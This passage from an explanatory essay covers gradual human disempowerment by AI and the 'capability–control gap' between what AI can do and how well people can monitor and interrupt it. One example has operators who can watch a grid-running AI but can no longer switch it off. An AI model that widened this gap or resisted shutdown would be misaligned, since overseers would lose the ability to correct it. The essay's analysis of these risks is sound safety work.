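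Owning capital might not protect people's influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of the aristocrats stayed rich for generations, which illustrates the difference between wealth and influence.

Rivalry between states makes this harder to prevent. A country could require humans to make important decisions, even if its economy grew more slowly as a result. If other countries didn't do the same, Kulveit and colleagues warn, the most powerful economies might be the ones whose people had the least influence. A government that cared about relative gains would then have a reason to disempower its own citizens.

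*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes these gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, since people losing their incomes might vote to restrict AI, or riot, while they still could. Kulveit and colleagues answer this sort of objection by arguing that better surveillance and persuasion could make resistance difficult. Much would depend on whether people noticed early that they were losing power, which rising living standards might hide.

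### The gap between capability and control

People may be tempted to judge their position by whether AI is improving faster than their ability to control it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call the difference the *capability–control gap*:

*G*(*t*) = *C*_AI(*t*) − *C*_control(*t*)

The first term stands for what AI systems can do at time *t* that has serious consequences. The second stands for how well developers, governments and technical safeguards can together evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens.

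Sienicki and Sienicki stress that whether a gap is widening or constant does not determine whether it is safe. Suppose safeguards become inadequate when the gap reaches 10. A gap that grows from 2 to 6 is still safe, while one that stays at 12 or shrinks from 20 to 15 is unsafe throughout.

Nobody can measure these numbers at present. Amounts of compute can be compared with each other, but there is no common unit for an AI system's abilities and an inspector's. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore use the formula only as shorthand, and recommend checking separately whether the safeguards against each kind of failure are good enough for a particular system. A very capable AI that can read a database but not change it may need less supervision than a weaker one that can do both.

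A single score could also hide the loss of control that matters most. Suppose an AI runs a city's power grid. Its operators get better every year at monitoring the AI, so their overall control score rises, but they forget how to run the grid themselves. They can then see exactly what the AI is doing but can't switch it off.
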